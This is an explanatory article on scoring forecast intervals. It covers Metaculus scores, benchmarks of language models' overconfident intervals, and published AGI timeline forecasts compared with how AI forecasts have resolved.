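Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, chose log scores because one of its main goals is to forecast "consequential tail events". On a numeric question, forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible answers. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site limits extreme scores by adding 0.01 to the probability density across the range, so that it is never zero there, and by capping the density at about 35. If the answer falls above or below the range, Metaculus scores the probability that the forecaster placed on that side, as it would for a yes/no question.

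Metaculus publishes two scores based on the log score. The Baseline score compares the forecast with a flat distribution, which gets 0. On numeric questions, the best possible score is +183 and the worst is −230, and these limits imply that doubling the height of the forecast's density curve at the answer adds about 35 points. The Peer score compares the forecaster's log score with those of everyone else on the same question, so the Peer scores for each question add up to zero. This comparison helps because some questions are much harder than others, so raw scores are directly comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

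Both scores are averages over the whole time that a question is scheduled to be open. A forecast counts until the forecaster changes it, and the time before someone's first forecast scores zero. In tournaments, Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their Peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. It calls this method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. With only a few questions, the squaring could make it profitable to gamble on an extreme forecast.

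### Scores for beginners

Greenberg argues that proper scores can be too confusing for training. He developed his own rules for Calibrate Your Judgment, an online program that ClearerThinking.org made with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In user tests, people expected to gain points when their interval contained the answer and lose points when it didn't. Even with a constant added to make some scores positive, the interval score doesn't work that way, because a wide interval that contains the answer can score worse than a narrow one that just misses. The score also gives no extra credit for an answer in the middle of the interval, and it heavily penalises people who admit they have no idea by giving an enormous range. One terrible forecast can wipe out the gains from many good ones.

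Greenberg's "Distance" rule gives up to 10 points when the answer is in the middle of a narrow interval. The score falls almost to zero when the answer is at either end of the interval and becomes negative when it is outside, but no forecast can lose more than about 57 points. His "Order of magnitude" rule does the same on a log scale. He speculates that users learn faster from feedback they can grasp within seconds, but he presents no experiment that tests this.

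He acknowledges that neither rule is proper, and the incentive to be dishonest can be large. Suppose a trainee's beliefs about the year of an event follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. The honest 90% interval extends about 16 years either side of the middle and has an expected score of 5.2 points under the Distance rule. An interval extending 25 years either side has an expected score of about 5.6, even though it has a 99% chance of containing the answer. That bias might help people whose intervals start out too narrow, but trainees who learned to maximise their points would end up giving intervals that are too wide.

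### Language models' intervals

Researchers have begun to apply these measures to AI language models. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 articles from earlier in 2025. Some questions tested searching more than foresight, such as one that asked for the death toll, confirmed by October 2025, of an air crash in June.

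No model reached a 90% hit rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance can account for only two or three percentage points of each model's shortfall.

GPT-5.1 had a hit rate of 74.6%, slightly below GPT-5.4's, but a clearly better interval score on the log scale. The difference in hit rate is small enough to be due to chance, so ranking the two models by hit rate would not have shown the more important difference between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly on both measures. Its intervals were fairly wide, yet they contained the answer only 68% of the time.

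Hit rates were above 80% for most models when the true answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle with scale. Part of the decline may come from grouping the questions by their true answers. The top group then includes many quantities that turned out surprisingly large, and even a calibrated forecaster would miss more of those.

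When the prompt for an interval did not specify 90%, GPT-5.4's hit rate fell to 68% and its average log interval score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since this test. Newer models in the test generally had higher hit rates than older ones from the same company, so the current models may do better. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey from August, reports that language-model forecasters often have calibration problems.

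Some tests have found much lower hit rates. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as how common certain health conditions are. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but more reasoning did not consistently help.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduced FermiEval, a test that asks for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. They tested small, cheap models, whose 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when they asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Like Alpert and Raiffa's students, the model hardly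 responded to the confidence level.

The researchers corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They took a separate set of questions with known answers and measured how far each answer fell outside or inside the model's interval. For 99% intervals, they found the margin that would have captured about 99% of those answers and added it to both ends of every new interval. This brought hit rates close to their targets and improved interval scores by about 25% for 90% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals, so the gain in coverage outweighed the score's penalty for wider intervals.

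This method resembles the proposal to stretch people's ranges by a constant factor, but it is more dependable for a model, because a fixed model can't narrow its ranges in anticipation of the correction, as a person could. The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and it holds on average across questions, not for each one. The method also adds the same margin to every interval, including those that were already wide enough.

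Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned internally to each possible answer. For 90% intervals, this raised the hit rate from 63% to 85% but worsened the interval score from 27.9 to 33.3, so the change would have looked like an improvement if they had measured only the hit rate.

The choice of score can reverse the apparent effect of capability. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared more than two dozen models on forecasts about simulated worlds. More capable models did better on yes/no questions (a correlation of +0.45) but worse on numeric questions about the same worlds when the forecasts looked far ahead and were scored with the CRPS (−0.42). The question format did not cause the reversal, because the more capable models came out ahead again when the researchers converted the numeric forecasts into yes/no forecasts about a single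 threshold. The errors were in the upper tail, which a single threshold can miss but the CRPS includes because it scores the forecast at every threshold.

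## Forecasts of AGI given as distributions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Its arrival date is hard to put an interval on because AGI could be decades away or never arrive. Samotsvety (2023) published an unusually detailed attempt. The group, which Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started, has a public track record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. Eight of its members made their AGI forecasts in January 2023, before GPT-4 was released.

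Samotsvety counted AGI as having arrived once someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to unmask the AI and human participants try hard to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the participants. It has to compete with someone who beats 95% of the population on knowledge questions and can consult experts. The group acknowledged that judges might still unmask an AI long after it had become very capable, and told forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

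Each forecaster gave the probability of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years by which that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. These years are quantiles, and the 50% year is the median.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Lowest or earliest answer | 20% | 44% | 67% | 2025 | 2034 | 2075 |
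| Highest or latest answer | 40% | 75% | 93% | 2028 | 2060 | never |
| Published "95% CI" | 16–45% | 41–84% | 62–99% | 2024–2028 | 2024–2059 | 2008–2320 |

Someone given only the median, 2041, would not know that the group saw a 10% chance of AGI within about three years and a 19% chance of none by 2100. The forecast is also very lopsided, with the 10% year 3 years after 2023, the median 18 years after and the 90% year 141 years after. A lognormal distribution of years from 2023, with 10% and 90% quantiles of 3 and 141, fits the later answers fairly well. It gives a median of about 2044, a 57% chance by 2050 and an 81% chance by 2100. But it gives only a 24% chance by 2030, so anyone who rebuilt the forecast in Squiggle from those two quantiles would understate the chance of AGI by then.

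### Disagreement is not uncertainty

The "95% CI" row shows how much the forecasters disagreed. Samotsvety calculated it as the average answer plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. In the 50% column, it runs from 2024 to 2059, but interpolating between the forecasters' answers puts the chance of AGI arriving between those years at roughly 60%, not 95%.

The averaged 10% and 90% years give an approximate 80% range for the arrival of AGI, from 2026 to 2164. The group also published an "80% CI" for the 50% year, from 2030 to 2053. A reader who mistook this 23-year interval for the range of arrival dates would have a range one-sixth as wide as the correct one.

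For the 90% year, the "95% CI" starts in 2008, fifteen years before the forecast, although nobody named a year earlier than 2075. The calculation assumes that answers are spread symmetrically around their average, as in a bell curve, but forecast dates can't be earlier than the present and have no upper limit. Doing the same calculation on the logarithm of the number of years from 2023 gives about 2057 to 2449.

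*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement among experts separately from each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveys the panel's 339 experts every month. In one survey question, experts forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles would provide in 2030. The middle half of the experts gave medians between 10% and 40%. A typical expert's own middle-50% range was 8% to 35%. Pooling the experts' full distributions, which combines their uncertainty and their disagreement, gives a middle-50% range of about 7% to 46%.

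Across all such questions, each expert's own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts the other 51%. If the two are about equal, a range that covers only one of them is about 30% too narrow. Murphy and colleagues warn under their charts of experts' medians that the bands "are not confidence intervals".

### Combining the forecasts

The method of pooling forecasts determines whether disagreement widens the final range. Suppose one forecaster is 90% sure AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is 90% sure it will arrive between 2058 and 2062. Averaging their endpoints gives 2043 to 2047, a period both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities year by year gives a distribution with two humps and a 90% interval from 2028 to about 2062.

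The middle of the Samotsvety forecast is about the same whether one averages the forecasters' years or their probabilities. The years by which the eight forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance average 2041. Their average probability, with straight lines drawn between each person's answers, also reaches 50% around 2041. The median of the eight years is a little earlier, 2038, because the two forecasters who named 2050 and 2060 pull the average up.

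The group also pooled the probabilities with the geometric mean of odds. This method turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n forecasters' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. It gives 30%, 63% and 82% for the three years, almost the same as the simple averages. The two methods differ much more when one forecaster is far more confident than another. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the simple average is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%.

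Pooling is hardest at the late end, because two of the eight forecasters never reach 90%. Both put the chance that AGI ever arrives at between 80% and 90%, since some other catastrophe might come first. The average 90% year, 2164, therefore covers only the other six and leaves out the two who most doubted that AGI would ever come. A median can include all eight if "never" is ranked last, and it falls between 2200 and 2250.

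### The change since 2022

Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Based on its answers a few months later, in 2023, the chance of AGI within the same 20 years was about 53%.

The group gave several reasons for the increase. Its members had had more time to think, including about whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. They had also used the latest AI systems and seen what other people were building with them. Some still gave weight to statistical rules such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of past failures. But the group now relied more on thinking through AI progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without such a war.

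Part of the increase may not reflect changed beliefs. The 2022 question defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap, full substitutes for human labour would, which is probably a harder standard than a Turing test. Eleven people answered it, and their estimates for the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

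### Other forecasts, before and since

The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles directly. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120. The median for nine AI specialists was 2046, with an interval of 2029 to 2100. These intervals combine the forecasters' own quantiles, so they reflect a typical participant's uncertainty and largely omit disagreement between participants, whereas the "95% CI" rows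 mainly reflect disagreement.

How AGI is defined can matter more than the width of the interval. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 superforecasters about AI that could fully and cheaply substitute for human labour, or have an equally profound effect. They gave this a 13% chance of happening by 2070, although the superforecasters who answered the Turing-test question had given AI a 50% chance of passing the test by 2060.

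Metaculus' definition of general AI includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and other tasks, such as assembling a model car. In February 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and the 25% and 75% quantiles were October 2026 and April 2038. Forecasters therefore put half of the probability outside that range. By late October 2025, the median had moved later, to June 2033, and the range had widened to between October 2028 and June 2045.

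The monthly expert panel forecast the arrival of AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the quartiles of their forecast for the date were 2039, 2050 and 2065.

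This format allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives, but it makes the median easy to misquote. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would ever arrive, and 2050 was their median date if it did, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 was about 40%. The overall probability of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

| Forecast | Made in | Median | Range | Probability inside the range |
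|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 2060 | 2035–2120 | 90% |
| Tournament AI specialists | October 2022 | 2046 | 2029–2100 | 90% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 2041 | 2026–2164 | about 80% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 2033 | 2028–2045 | 50% |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039–2065 | 50%, if AGI comes before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model to forecast a narrower milestone than AGI called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a mid-2026 update, one of the project's three forecasters gave a 60% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought were too confident. All four probabilities are conditional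 on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, so they should be higher than unconditional ones.

A computed distribution can still depend heavily on one guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one of the model's 33 parameters could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially.

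The mid-2026 update added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### How resolved AI forecasts have fared

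Nobody can yet score most of these AGI forecasts, but many shorter-range forecasts of AI progress have resolved. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

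A median that is too low doesn't show that a range was too narrow, because a wide range might still contain the outcome. Todd also checked his own ranges on five questions. One contained the outcome, and two more seemed on course to when their questions resolved at the end of 2026. The other two missed by a lot. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early.

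Todd doesn't state the confidence level of his ranges, which determines whether three hits out of five is a poor result. He made these forecasts for the expert panel, which collects 25% and 75% quantiles. If his ranges ran between those quantiles, he should have expected about half of them to miss, so three hits out of five is normal. If they were 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least twice only 8% of the time, assuming the questions were independent.

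The tournament is a larger test, with 38 of its 172 questions resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results. Superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models reached on three benchmarks, while experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Superforecasters had given 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

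If these figures are the chances of progress at least that fast, only the olympiad result, at under 5%, fell outside the superforecasters' pooled 90% range, and all four results fell within the experts' range. All four still came faster than both groups' median forecasts. If the questions were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results.

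But the questions were not independent, because faster progress in AI raises every score at once. The chance of seeing all four results could be as high as the smallest of their probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The actual chance is somewhere between that limit and the figure that assumes independence. For the experts, it is between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

The same reasoning applies to hit rates. If n intervals have misses with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information about calibration as this many independent intervals:

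n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty intervals with a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes provide less evidence about calibration than two independent intervals would. A calibrated forecaster who answers many questions about AI will therefore usually do well on nearly all of them and occasionally do badly on nearly all of them. Twenty independent misses would be overwhelming evidence that the ranges were too narrow, but twenty misses in the same direction might come from one wrong belief about the pace of AI.

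Todd's explanation of his errors fits this account. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also notes that scores on several benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability.

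Some AI forecasts were accurate or too fast. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress, with results at the end of 2025. The medians were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and too high on a software engineering test (88%, against 80.9%). They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%) and on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion, against $30.4 billion). *AI 2027* was too fast overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

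The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress on climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Errors in both directions on unrelated subjects are better evidence of overprecision than a run of low AI forecasts, provided that the outcomes fell outside the forecasters' ranges and not just far from their medians.
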